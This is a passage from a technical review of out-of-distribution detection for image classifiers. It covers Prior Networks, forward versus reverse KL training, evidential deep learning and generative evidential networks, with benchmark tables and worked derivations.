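Here $\alpha(x)$ is the network's output. The target for outliers is flat. The target $\hat\alpha$ for ID inputs has a fixed strength (1,000 for MNIST and SVHN, 100 for CIFAR-10), and its mean gives nearly all the probability to the labelled class. Each other class gets a small share $\epsilon$, because a mean of exactly zero would make the target infinitely sharp and hard to learn. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales also added the ordinary cross-entropy to the loss.

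Malinin and Gales trained only the MNIST network on generated outliers. They made these with factor analysis, a simple linear generative model that turned codes of 50 random numbers into images. They increased the variance of the codes so that the images would fall near the edge of the training data. They used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers for the SVHN network and CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 network, and left generating outliers for more complex images to later work.

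### Results on clean images

The table gives the AUROC of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation, runs one network many times with random units switched off.

| OOD test | Standard network, entropy | Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | Prior Network, largest probability | Prior Network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
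| LSUN | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.946 |

The improvement is larger than the variation between training runs. A follow-up paper, *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018), reported standard deviations over five runs of at most 0.003 for the Prior Network and 0.013 for the standard network. The error rate rose slightly, from 8.0% to 8.5%.

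The Dirichlet itself contributed little to these results. The largest probability, which uses only the Dirichlet's mean, did almost as well as differential entropy. Malinin and Gales attribute the similar scores to the data, because clean CIFAR-10 images are rarely ambiguous. Only the Prior Network had trained on outliers, which probably explains most of its advantage.

Such experiments can define outliers loosely. One of the MNIST tests used digits from Semeion, a small collection of handwritten digits without the blank margin that surrounds MNIST digits. The Prior Network separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.929 for the standard network. But Semeion has the same ten classes as MNIST, so the shift is covariate, and a high uncertainty score on a legible digit may be a false alarm.

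### Noisy digits

Malinin and Gales needed ambiguous ID inputs to test the Dirichlet in cases where it should help. They began with three Gaussian clusters in a plane, one per class. When the clusters overlapped heavily, the entropy of the mean was high both in the overlap and far from the data, but differential entropy was high only outside the data.

They then made MNIST ambiguous by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs during training and testing. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, on pixels that range from −1 to 1. The OOD inputs came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

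| Score | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, entropy | 0.988 | 0.584 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.993 | 0.791 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 0.995 | 0.223 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 1.000 | 0.998 |

This is the strongest result in the 2018 paper for a distribution over predictions, although the comparison is again uneven because the other networks were trained without outliers. However, the Prior Network's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.223, far below chance, so it was usually higher for the noisy digits than for the noisy characters. The order would have been the reverse if the network had produced the intended narrow peak for ambiguous digits and flat distribution for outliers.

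### Forward and reverse KL divergence

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) traced this kind of failure to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The 2018 loss uses the forward order, with the target distribution first.

The problem arises because each training image comes with a single label and not with a suitable Dirichlet. Suppose there are two classes, and the target parameters are 101 for the labelled class and 1 for the other. Suppose also that an input is truly ambiguous, so that half of all images like it carry each label. The network then faces two conflicting targets for the same input, $D_1 = \mathrm{Dir}(101, 1)$ and $D_2 = \mathrm{Dir}(1, 101)$, and has to output one Dirichlet $q$. With the forward order, the average loss is

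$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(D_1 \,\|\, q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(D_2 \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}D_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}D_2 \,\|\, q\big) + \text{constant}$$

The effective target is a mixture with one peak at each end, at certainty for the first class and at certainty for the second. Forward KL heavily penalises $q$ for having little density where the target has a lot, so $q$ has to cover both peaks. A Dirichlet can do this only with parameters below 1, and the best fit is about (0.21, 0.21). With the order reversed, the average loss is

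$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, D_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, D_2) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(51, 51)\big) + \text{constant}$$

Reverse KL averages the logarithms of the target densities instead of the densities themselves. Apart from a constant, the log density of a Dirichlet is linear in its parameters, so the result is a single Dirichlet with the average parameters. It has one narrow peak, where the classes have equal probabilities.

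| Case | Parameters | Strength | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input, forward KL | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.46 | −1.92 |
| Ambiguous input, reverse KL | (51, 51) | 102 | 0.005 | −1.59 |
| Target for outliers | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.19 | 0 |

Under forward KL, the ambiguous input has a lower strength and higher mutual information than an outlier, but its differential entropy is lower. This matches the noisy-digit results, where mutual information ranked the inputs backwards and differential entropy ranked them correctly. If this is the explanation, the good result for differential entropy came from a network that produced the wrong shape for ambiguous inputs.

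Malinin and Gales confirmed the analysis on three overlapping clusters, with outliers in a thin shell around them. After forward training, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data, whereas reverse training made it low throughout the data and high outside it.

Reverse KL also made the classifier more accurate. Without added cross-entropy, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.7% with forward training, 7.5% with reverse training and 8.0% for a standard network. The reverse loss doesn't need added cross-entropy because it approximately contains the usual classification loss, plus terms that drive the strength towards a set value. Researchers later proved that several losses in this family are equivalent. With mutual information as the score and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, reverse training raised the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.957 on LSUN and from 0.924 to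 0.957 on TinyImageNet.

The choice of outliers still limited the method. A CIFAR-100 classifier that used TinyImageNet images as outliers had an AUROC of 1.000 on LSUN but only 0.578 on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of five standard networks, which used no outliers, reached 0.765 on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales attribute the low CIFAR-10 result to the training outliers and the classifier's limited accuracy, not to the loss.

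Prior Networks were also trained on generated outliers called adversarial examples, which are training images altered slightly to change the classifier's answer. In the 2018 follow-up, adding these to the CIFAR-100 outliers helped detect attacks but barely affected ordinary OOD detection. The AUROC on LSUN rose from 0.946 to 0.951, which is within the variation between runs. The 2019 paper gave adversarial images a target of 2 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, to train the network to give the right answer with high uncertainty. Attackers then needed many more steps to change the answer without raising the uncertainty.

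### A wider gap between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, argue that reverse KL does not separate ambiguous in-domain inputs from outliers well enough. They compare two Dirichlets with a strength of 102. Mutual information is 0.0008 for the confident one, (0.01, 0.01, 101.98), and 0.0097 for the ambiguous one, (34, 34, 34). Ambiguity raises mutual information even when the strength stays the same, which makes an input look more like an outlier.

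This hardly matters with three classes, because the flat Dirichlet has mutual information of 0.27, still far above 0.0097. The argument is stronger with many classes. If an input could equally be any of 100 classes, the average target is 2 per class and the mutual information is 0.23, compared with 1 and 0.42 for an outlier. Few real images are that ambiguous. But a measure of unfamiliarity should not closely track ordinary mistakes, and Nandy and colleagues also found that trained Prior Networks assign lower strength to the ID images they misclassify. On CIFAR-10, using the strength of a network trained with reverse KL to detect its errors gave an AUROC of 0.887, almost as high as the 0.896 from using its largest probability.

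Their solution is to give outliers a shape that no ID input should have. They set $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, control the mean with cross-entropy, and control the strength with a separate term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\Big[-\ln p_y - \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma(z_k)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\ln p_k - \frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma(z_k)\Big]$$

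The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1. A positive $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ rewards high scores on ID inputs, and a negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ rewards negative scores on outliers, which make the Dirichlet parameters smaller than 1. In practice, training broke down when the strength itself replaced the sigmoids, because the strength has no upper limit and outweighs the cross-entropy. If both weights are zero, the loss reduces to outlier exposure.

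An outlier should then get parameters such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which push the density to the edges and corners of the simplex. The mutual information is 0.84, three times that of the flat Dirichlet. Reverse KL removed this many-peaked shape from ambiguous inputs, but here it is used deliberately. It is harder to interpret than a flat distribution because, taken literally, it means that the input almost certainly has a clear class but the network does not know which, whereas an OOD input belongs to none of the classes. If each class starts with a count of 1, a parameter of 0.1 also implies negative evidence.

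Differential entropy no longer works as a score, because it is very low for a density concentrated at the corners. Its AUROC was 0.06 for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on TinyImageNet. Nandy and colleagues use mutual information or the strength instead.

They trained only on real outliers, which they consider more practical and more effective than generated ones, and did not tune on the test sources. In the table, the first two methods use the largest probability as the score and the others use mutual information.

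| ID data (training outliers) | OOD test | Standard | Outlier exposure | Reverse KL | New loss, $\lambda_{\text{out}} > 0$ | New loss, $\lambda_{\text{out}} < 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100) | TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100) | LSUN | 0.903 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | TinyImageNet | 0.688 | 0.895 | 0.838 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
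| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | LSUN | 0.725 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet (ImageNet) | CIFAR-10 | 0.769 | 0.913 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Outlier exposure, which trains an ordinary softmax classifier, beat the reverse-KL Prior Network in four of the five rows, so predicting a Dirichlet was not in itself an advantage when both methods used the same outliers. The new loss did better than both, but the unusual shape accounts for only part of the gain. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, Nandy and colleagues also set $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ to zero, which leaves only the reward for high scores on ID inputs. The AUROC was 0.936 on TinyImageNet and 0.959 on LSUN, within 0.01 of the full method.

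They also trained a two-way classifier to separate ID images from the training outliers, without class labels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the 100 varied classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers, it matched the full method's 0.990 on TinyImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and only the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers, it scored 0.848 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.945 for the full method, and 0.654 on a collection of textures, compared with 0.852.

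## 2018: evidential deep learning without outliers

Prior Networks learn from training outliers what to output for unfamiliar inputs, so their results depend on which outliers the designer chose. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) trained a network to output a Dirichlet distribution using ordinary labelled data alone in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. They called the method evidential deep learning (EDL), a name that now also covers the family of methods that followed. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which is meant to be close to zero for an input unlike the training data.

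### Belief, evidence and vacuity

The vocabulary comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory. Ordinary probability divides all of its weight among the individual classes, while Dempster–Shafer theory can also put weight, called belief mass, on a set of classes as a whole. Mass on {cat, dog} is belief that the picture shows one or the other, and mass on the set of all classes represents not knowing the class. Subjective logic connects these belief masses to Dirichlet distributions. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, describes it as an extension of probabilistic logic that also expresses uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

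Sensoy and colleagues use a simple version, in which each of the $K$ classes has a belief mass $b_k$ and the set of all classes has the remaining mass $u$, the vacuity. The masses sum to one, and all of them follow from the evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each class:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The 1 in the first formula comes from two choices, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*. The more general rule in subjective logic is $\alpha_k = e_k + a_k W$, where the base rate $a_k$ is the prior probability of class $k$ and the prior weight $W$ sets how much the prior counts relative to the evidence. Sensoy and colleagues chose $a_k = 1/K$ and $W = K$, so an input with no evidence gets the flat Dirichlet. The mean probability of a class,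 $\alpha_k/S$, then equals $b_k + u/K$, the belief in that class plus an equal share of the vacuity.

Suppose a ten-class network assigns a belief of 0.8 to the first class and 0 to the others. The vacuity is 0.2, so the strength is $S = 10/0.2 = 50$, the evidence for the first class is $50 \times 0.8 = 40$, and the Dirichlet parameters are (41, 1, …, 1). The parameters (5, …, 5) also have a strength of 50 and a vacuity of 0.2, even though their evidence is split evenly among the classes, because vacuity depends only on the total amount of evidence.

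Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, gave the name dissonance to uncertainty from conflicting evidence. For beliefs in single classes, it is

$$\mathrm{Diss} = \sum_{k} b_k \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j \, \mathrm{Bal}(j,k)}{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j}$$

where the balance $\mathrm{Bal}(j,k)$ is 1 if the two beliefs are equal and 0 if only one of them is positive. A class with no rivals contributes nothing.

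| Parameters | Belief | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (41, 1, …, 1) | 0.8 for one class | 0.2 | 0 |
| (5, …, 5) | 0.08 for every class | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, …, 1) | none | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same entropy but differ in both vacuity and dissonance. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) concludes from a similar comparison that entropy cannot distinguish inputs near a class boundary from OOD inputs.

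The 2018 method fixes the prior weight at the number of classes, $K$, so a confident prediction among many classes requires a great deal of evidence. In *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022) consider 100 possible outcomes, one of which has occurred 100 times and the others never. The mean probability of that outcome is only about one half, whereas with two possible outcomes it would be 0.99. They propose a weight that starts at $K$ and falls quickly towards 2 as evidence arrives.

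How much the theory of evidence adds is debatable. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2018) asked why the theory was preferable to using a Dirichlet in an ordinary Bayesian setting. The formulas support the reviewer's doubt. The network never puts belief on a set such as {cat, dog}, which is the main thing that Dempster–Shafer theory allows and probability theory does not. A Bayesian who starts from a flat prior and treats the evidence as counts gets the same Dirichlet and the same mean. The theory then adds only an interpretation and a convenient score between 0 and 1.

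### The squared-error loss

The network is an ordinary classifier with a ReLU in place of the softmax, so its outputs cannot be negative. Because every $\alpha_k$ is at least 1, a confident mean requires a high strength. With ten classes, a mean probability of 0.99 requires a strength of at least 900. A loss that rewards confident correct predictions therefore also raises the evidence, so labelled data alone can influence the strength.

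Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. The vector $y$ represents the label, with 1 for the correct class $c$ and 0 for the others.

- The negative log of the correct class's mean probability is $\ln S - \ln \alpha_c$.
- The expected cross-entropy, averaged over the probability vectors that the Dirichlet generates, is $\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_c)$, where the digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln \Gamma$.
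- The expected squared error is the average of $\sum_k (y_k - \pi_k)^2$ over the same vectors.

They chose the squared error. Expanding one term of its sum gives $y_k^2 - 2y_k\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_k] + \mathbb{E}[\pi_k^2]$, and the last part equals $\mathbb{E}[\pi_k]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\pi_k)$. Substituting the mean and variance of a Dirichlet gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \underbrace{\Big(y_k - \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\Big)^2}_{\text{prediction error}} + \underbrace{\frac{\alpha_k (S - \alpha_k)}{S^2 (S+1)}}_{\text{variance}}$$

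When the Dirichlet parameters are (41, 1, …, 1) and the first class is correct, the error is 0.036 and the variance is 0.006. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance is smaller than the error for every class. They interpret this to mean that the loss prioritizes fitting the labels. They also prove that the error falls when the correct class gains evidence and when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some.

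They preferred this loss because the other two produced excessively high beliefs and less stable performance in experiments, and they left the explanation to later work. The formulas suggest a possible explanation. If the correct class has evidence of 40 and the others have none, one more unit lowers the first loss, which is logarithmic, about three times as much as it lowers the squared-error loss. At evidence of 990, the ratio is about 40. The logarithmic loss therefore keeps pushing the evidence upwards long after the squared-error loss has levelled off.

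*Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, an online demonstration by the first author, Sensoy, reports the average evidence for correctly classified MNIST test digits after 50 passes through the training data. It was 56 with the squared error, about 15,000 with the expected cross-entropy and about 20,000 with the logarithmic loss. The last two networks also used an exponential instead of a ReLU to produce the evidence, and a weaker penalty on large weights, so the losses are not the only cause of the difference.

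### The penalty on misleading evidence

A network may learn that a large ring is evidence for the digit 0, but some 6s contain a similar ring. If such 6s are rare, reducing the evidence for 0 whenever a ring appears can cost more on the 0s than it saves on the 6s, so some misleading evidence remains. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero when the network cannot classify an image correctly. They added a penalty:

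$$\lambda_t \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \tilde\alpha) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\pi; 1, \dots, 1)\big), \qquad \tilde\alpha_k = y_k + (1 - y_k)\,\alpha_k$$

In $\tilde\alpha$, the correct class's parameter is reset to 1 and the others are unchanged, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. If the network outputs (41, 1, …, 1) and the first class is correct, every entry of $\tilde\alpha$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If another class is correct, the divergence is 13.42. For an output of (5, …, 5), the divergence is 4.50 whichever class is correct.

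The weight is $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$, where $t$ counts passes through the training data, so the penalty reaches full strength at the tenth pass. If the penalty started at full strength, it could drive the evidence to zero for images that the network misclassifies early in training but would otherwise learn to classify correctly.

The penalty also counteracts a side effect of the variance term. When the evidence is split evenly among the classes, adding more in equal amounts reduces the variance without changing the error. The squared-error loss is therefore lower for (5, …, 5), at 0.92, than for the flat Dirichlet, at 0.98, so a network that cannot tell the classes apart could lower its loss by raising the evidence for all of them. The penalty of 4.50 is far larger than this reduction.

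But the penalty is so strong that it largely removes the distinction between conflicting and missing evidence. In a lecture, *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* (2021), Şensoy illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with evidence of 9 for each of three classes. If a training image could equally be any of the three, however, the full loss is lowest when each class has evidence of only about 0.08, which gives a vacuity of 0.93. For a digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9, the loss is lowest when each of the two has evidence of about 0.13, and the vacuity is 0.98. The penalty applies to evidence for 9 when the label is 4 and to evidence for 4 when the label is 9, so it suppresses both.

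The demonstration network behaved similarly. Sensoy overlaid a 0 and a 6, and a softmax network classified the result as 0 with a probability of 0.90. The evidential network with the squared-error loss produced no evidence for any digit, so the vacuity was 1.0. This is much better than a confident 0, but it doesn't indicate that the image resembles two particular digits. High vacuity in a network trained this way may mean that an input is either unfamiliar or hard to classify.

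### Tests on digits, letters and unfamiliar animals

The first test in the 2018 paper used a single MNIST image of a 1, which Sensoy and colleagues rotated anticlockwise by up to 180 degrees. The network was LeNet, a small design from the 1990s. With a softmax output, it misclassified the digit with high probability, as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. With the evidential output, the class probabilities fell and the vacuity rose sharply after about 50 degrees. Since a rotated 1 is still a 1, this is a covariate shift, and classifying the image correctly would have been better than reporting high uncertainty.

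Two larger tests used semantic shift. In one, networks trained on MNIST were tested on notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J instead of digits. In the other, networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) were tested on the other five (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer). The second test is harder because cats resemble dogs and automobiles resemble trucks. The baselines included a softmax network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights.

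| Method | Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Accuracy on the five known CIFAR-10 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 99.4 | 76 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.5 | 84 |
| Ensemble | 99.3 | 79 |
| Best Bayesian network | 99.3 | 84 |
| Evidential network | 99.3 | 83 |

The evidential output therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all. To compare uncertainty, Sensoy and colleagues plotted the share of unfamiliar images whose predictions had entropy below each possible value. In both tests, the evidential network's entropies were the closest to the maximum. This was impressive for a method that used no outliers and needed only one pass through one network, but the evidence for better detection is weaker than it appears from the plots.

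The plots cover only the unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about everything would get a perfect result. The paper does not report AUROC, which would have revealed this. The evidential network's entropy is fairly high even on familiar digits. Evidence of 56, the average for correctly classified digits in the demonstration, gives a mean probability of at most 0.86. If all the evidence supports one class, the entropy is 0.70, almost a third of the maximum of 2.30. The evidential network may therefore differ from the softmax network partly because it is less confident in general.

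Sensoy and colleagues also did not use vacuity in the OOD tests. They scored every method by entropy for fairness, because the other methods have no vacuity. The tests therefore could not show whether the Dirichlet's strength provides information about unfamiliar inputs that its mean does not.

They did use vacuity on images from the known classes. Accuracy on predictions below a vacuity threshold rose as the threshold fell, eventually reaching 100%. In the demonstration, vacuity was around 0.1 for correctly classified digits and 0.8 for misclassified ones. This helps avoid errors, but it confirms that vacuity can be high for difficult familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones.

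The last test used adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Sensoy and colleagues attacked each network using its own weights and increased $\epsilon$ step by step. They left out the ensemble because its training had already included adversarial examples. On MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout kept the highest accuracy but remained confident when it was wrong, while the evidential network's entropy was very high on its wrong answers. The results on the five CIFAR-10 classes were similar. The attack was designed only to cause mistakes, so the test gives little evidence of how the networks would handle an attack designed to keep their uncertainty low as well.

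### Evidence far from the training data

Both parts of the loss are sums over training images, so they set targets for the network's evidence only on those images. Generalisation extends the effect to similar images. The low confidence on letters was a by-product of training that the loss did not require. A letter plausibly activates fewer of the patterns that count as evidence for a digit, but a letter that contains a large ring could still produce strong evidence for 0.

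Hein and colleagues showed that as an input to a ReLU network is scaled up, each score eventually changes at a constant rate. If any of these rates is positive, the evidence grows without limit and the vacuity tends to zero. If all of them are negative, the evidence ends at zero and the vacuity at one. An evidential network can therefore be maximally uncertain far from the data, which a softmax network usually cannot, but the 2018 loss does not ensure this.

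A later paper from the same group, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), found the unwanted outcome in a simple case. The group trained a standard network and an evidential one on two classes of points in a plane and plotted their confidence. The evidential network was uncertain along the boundary between the classes, where the standard one was confident, but both were highly confident far from the data. The paper attributes the confidence far from the data to the lack of any link between the Dirichlet parameters and the distribution of the training data, and creates that link by training on generated outliers. Other researchers have since tried to fix the loss itself, for example by dropping the variance term.

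## 2020 to 2026: evidential networks trained on generated outliers

In 2020 Sensoy and colleagues published the generative evidential network (GEN), in which a generator produces outliers close to the training images. The evidence for a class measures how much more probable an input is in that class than among the outliers.

### Evidence as a density ratio

GEN has one output $f_k$ per class, and each output works as a separate two-way classifier that tells images of class $k$ from outliers. Let $P_k(x)$ be the density of images of class $k$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of outliers. If training uses equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x$ came from the class:

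$$\frac{P_k(x)}{P_k(x) + P_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The logarithmic loss for a two-way classifier is lowest when its sigmoid output $\sigma(f_k)$ equals this probability. Solving for $f_k$ gives

$$f_k(x) = \ln \frac{P_k(x)}{P_{\text{out}}(x)}, \qquad e_k = \exp\big(f_k(x)\big) = \frac{P_k(x)}{P_{\text{out}}(x)}, \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1$$

The network never has to model the density of images, which is very hard. It only has to tell two sets of images apart.

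If a ten-class network has a sigmoid output of 0.99 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, the evidence is 0.99/0.01 = 99 for the first class and about 0.01 for each of the rest, so the strength is 109 and the vacuity is 0.09. If all ten outputs are 0.01, which is impossible in a softmax network because its outputs must sum to 1, there is almost no evidence and the vacuity is 0.99.

The evidence does not behave like a count of observations, although Sensoy and colleagues call it a pseudocount. Doubling the training set leaves both densities unchanged, so the evidence stays the same, even though more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. The evidence also depends on the ratio of outliers to images of the class in the training data. With ten times as many outliers as images of the class, every evidence value would be ten times smaller.

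### Keeping the classes apart

The main part of the loss trains the two-way classifiers:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[\ln \sigma(f_k(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\big[\ln\big(1 - \sigma(f_k(x))\big)\big] \Big)$$

In their text, Sensoy and colleagues describe each output as separating its class from the other classes as well as from outliers. But in this formula only outliers serve as counterexamples. An image of an 8 never counts against the output for 3. The outliers help indirectly, because distorted 8s count against every output, including the one for 3. The direct pressure to separate the classes comes from a second term, adapted from the 2018 penalty on misleading evidence:

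$$\mathcal{L}_2 = (1 - \hat p_y)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_{-y}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\big)$$

Here $\hat p_y$ is the mean probability of the correct class, and $\alpha_{-y}$ contains the parameters of all the other classes. Suppose an image of a 4 gets evidence of 99 for 4, 40 for 9 and none for the other digits. The divergence is 12.5, the weight is 0.33, and the penalty is 4.1. The network can lower the penalty by removing evidence for 9 or by adding evidence for 4, which shrinks the weight. Raising the evidence for 4 to 999 would reduce the penalty to 0.6 with the evidence for 9 unchanged.

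A notebook that Sensoy and colleagues published with the paper differs from both the paper's text and its formulas. The code computes a loss that uses images of other classes as counterexamples, but then overwrites it with one that doesn't. In the second loss, a distorted 8 is a counterexample only for the 8 output, and the KL term has full weight for every image. Only the KL term therefore separates the classes. The change also undermines one reason for the design, which was to put the evidence for all classes on the same scale by comparing each class with the same outliers.

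The penalty makes the network too uncertain about some familiar images. The network in the notebook classified 9,890 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits correctly, but for 711 of those the entropy was above 2.07, close to the maximum of 2.30. Total evidence still separated the digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9994, because the clothing got even less evidence. An entropy threshold that rejected most of the misclassified digits would also reject hundreds of correctly classified ones.

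### Noise in the space of codes

GEN makes each outlier from a training image. The encoder of a variational autoencoder turns the image into a code $z$ of 50 numbers. A small network $G$ uses the code to set the spread of the random noise $\epsilon$ added to each number, and the decoder turns $z + \epsilon$ into a new image $\bar x$. Because every training image produces its own outliers, the generator cannot collapse to a few kinds of image or leave part of the data without outliers, both of which could happen with the boundary-generating GAN of Lee and colleagues.

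Too little noise would produce copies of the training images, and too much would produce images too different to be useful. To avoid setting the amount by hand, Sensoy and colleagues use two discriminators. $D'$ tries to tell original codes from noisy ones, and $D$ tries to tell training images from decoded outliers. The generator's objective is

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln D'(z + \epsilon) + \ln\big(1 - D(\bar x)\big)\big]$$

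The first term rewards $G$ for noisy codes that $D'$ classifies as real, which keeps the outliers similar to the training images. The second rewards $G$ for images that $D$ correctly classifies as generated, so $G$ is adversarial only to $D'$. The autoencoder, the generator and both discriminators train in alternation, so this method has no convergence guarantee either.

$D$'s task may be too easy. Decoded images tend to be blurry, so $D$ might recognise them even if $G$ added no noise. The classifier trains on the same blurry outliers and could learn to assign low evidence to blurry images instead of unfamiliar ones. Measuring the evidence it assigns to reconstructions of test images without added noise would show whether this happens.

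The outliers also vary only in ways that the decoder can express. Vernekar and colleagues made some of their outliers by moving away from the images the decoder can produce, but GEN does not do this.

### Results on five known and five unknown classes

Sensoy and colleagues repeated the tests of the 2018 paper with the same small LeNet design. GEN matched the 2018 evidential network's accuracy on both MNIST and the five known CIFAR-10 classes. Its predictions on letters and on the other five CIFAR-10 classes had very high entropy. On MNIST digits, GEN's entropy separated correct from incorrect predictions better than the 2018 network's. In a test with fast gradient sign method attacks, GEN's entropy approached the maximum as the attacks began to cause mistakes.

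This time there was also a test of detection, which the entropy plots do not measure. The networks trained on the first five classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and half of the test images came from the other five. With entropy as the score, GEN's AUROC on MNIST was 0.965, nearly equal to the 0.966 of Lee and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, GEN's AUROC was 0.775, the highest of the methods tested.

An AUROC of 0.775 is modest. If each photograph of a known class is paired with each photograph of an unknown class, the network was more uncertain about the known one in more than a fifth of the pairs. Sensoy and colleagues point out that entropy is also high for images of known classes that the network misclassifies, and it misclassified 17% of the known-class images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They compared GEN with anomaly detectors but not with the 2018 evidential network, so the test does not show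 how much the generated outliers contributed.

### Blind spots of a density ratio

A density ratio can be large where the training data is sparse, as long as the outliers are even sparser. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the ID data follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The ideal evidence is then

$$\frac{P_{\text{in}}(x)}{P_{\text{out}}(x)} = \exp\Big(\frac{(x-4)^2 - x^2}{2}\Big) = \exp(8 - 4x)$$

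At the centre of the training data, $x = 0$, this is about 3,000. At $x = 4$ it is 0.0003, which is correctly low. But at $x = -4$, which is just as far from the training data, it is about 26 billion, so the network would be far more certain there than on the most typical training input. Even the simplest two-way classifier can learn this function, because the function's logarithm is a straight line.

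Placing outliers on both sides solves the problem. If half of them have a mean of −4 and half a mean of 4, the evidence at $x = -4$ falls to 0.0007, while at $x = 0$ it is still about 3,000. A set of images has very many directions to cover, instead of the two on a line.

The evidence on familiar inputs also depends on the outliers. If the mean of the outliers moves from 4 to 2, the evidence at $x = 0$ drops from about 3,000 to 7. In a ten-class network with no evidence for the other classes, the vacuity at $x = 0$ would rise from 0.003 to 0.58, even though the training data hasn't changed.

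Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, found a similar blind spot with a different loss. They trained an evidential network on points in a plane and rewarded it for high vacuity on outliers in the two bottom corners. Vacuity was too low above the data and at the sides, where there were no outliers. They concluded that the choice of outliers is critical.

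One possible remedy is to make the two-way classifier evidential. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for classifiers that label every pixel of an image. An ordinary two-way classifier outputs 0.5 both where known and unknown pixels overlap and where it had no training data of either kind. With a Dirichlet output, the network can output strong evidence for both classes in the first case and little evidence for either in the second. At $x = -4$ in the example, the right output would be little evidence for either class. But evidential networks can also be wrongly confident far from their training data, so a Dirichlet output doesn't guarantee this result.

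### Near and distant outliers

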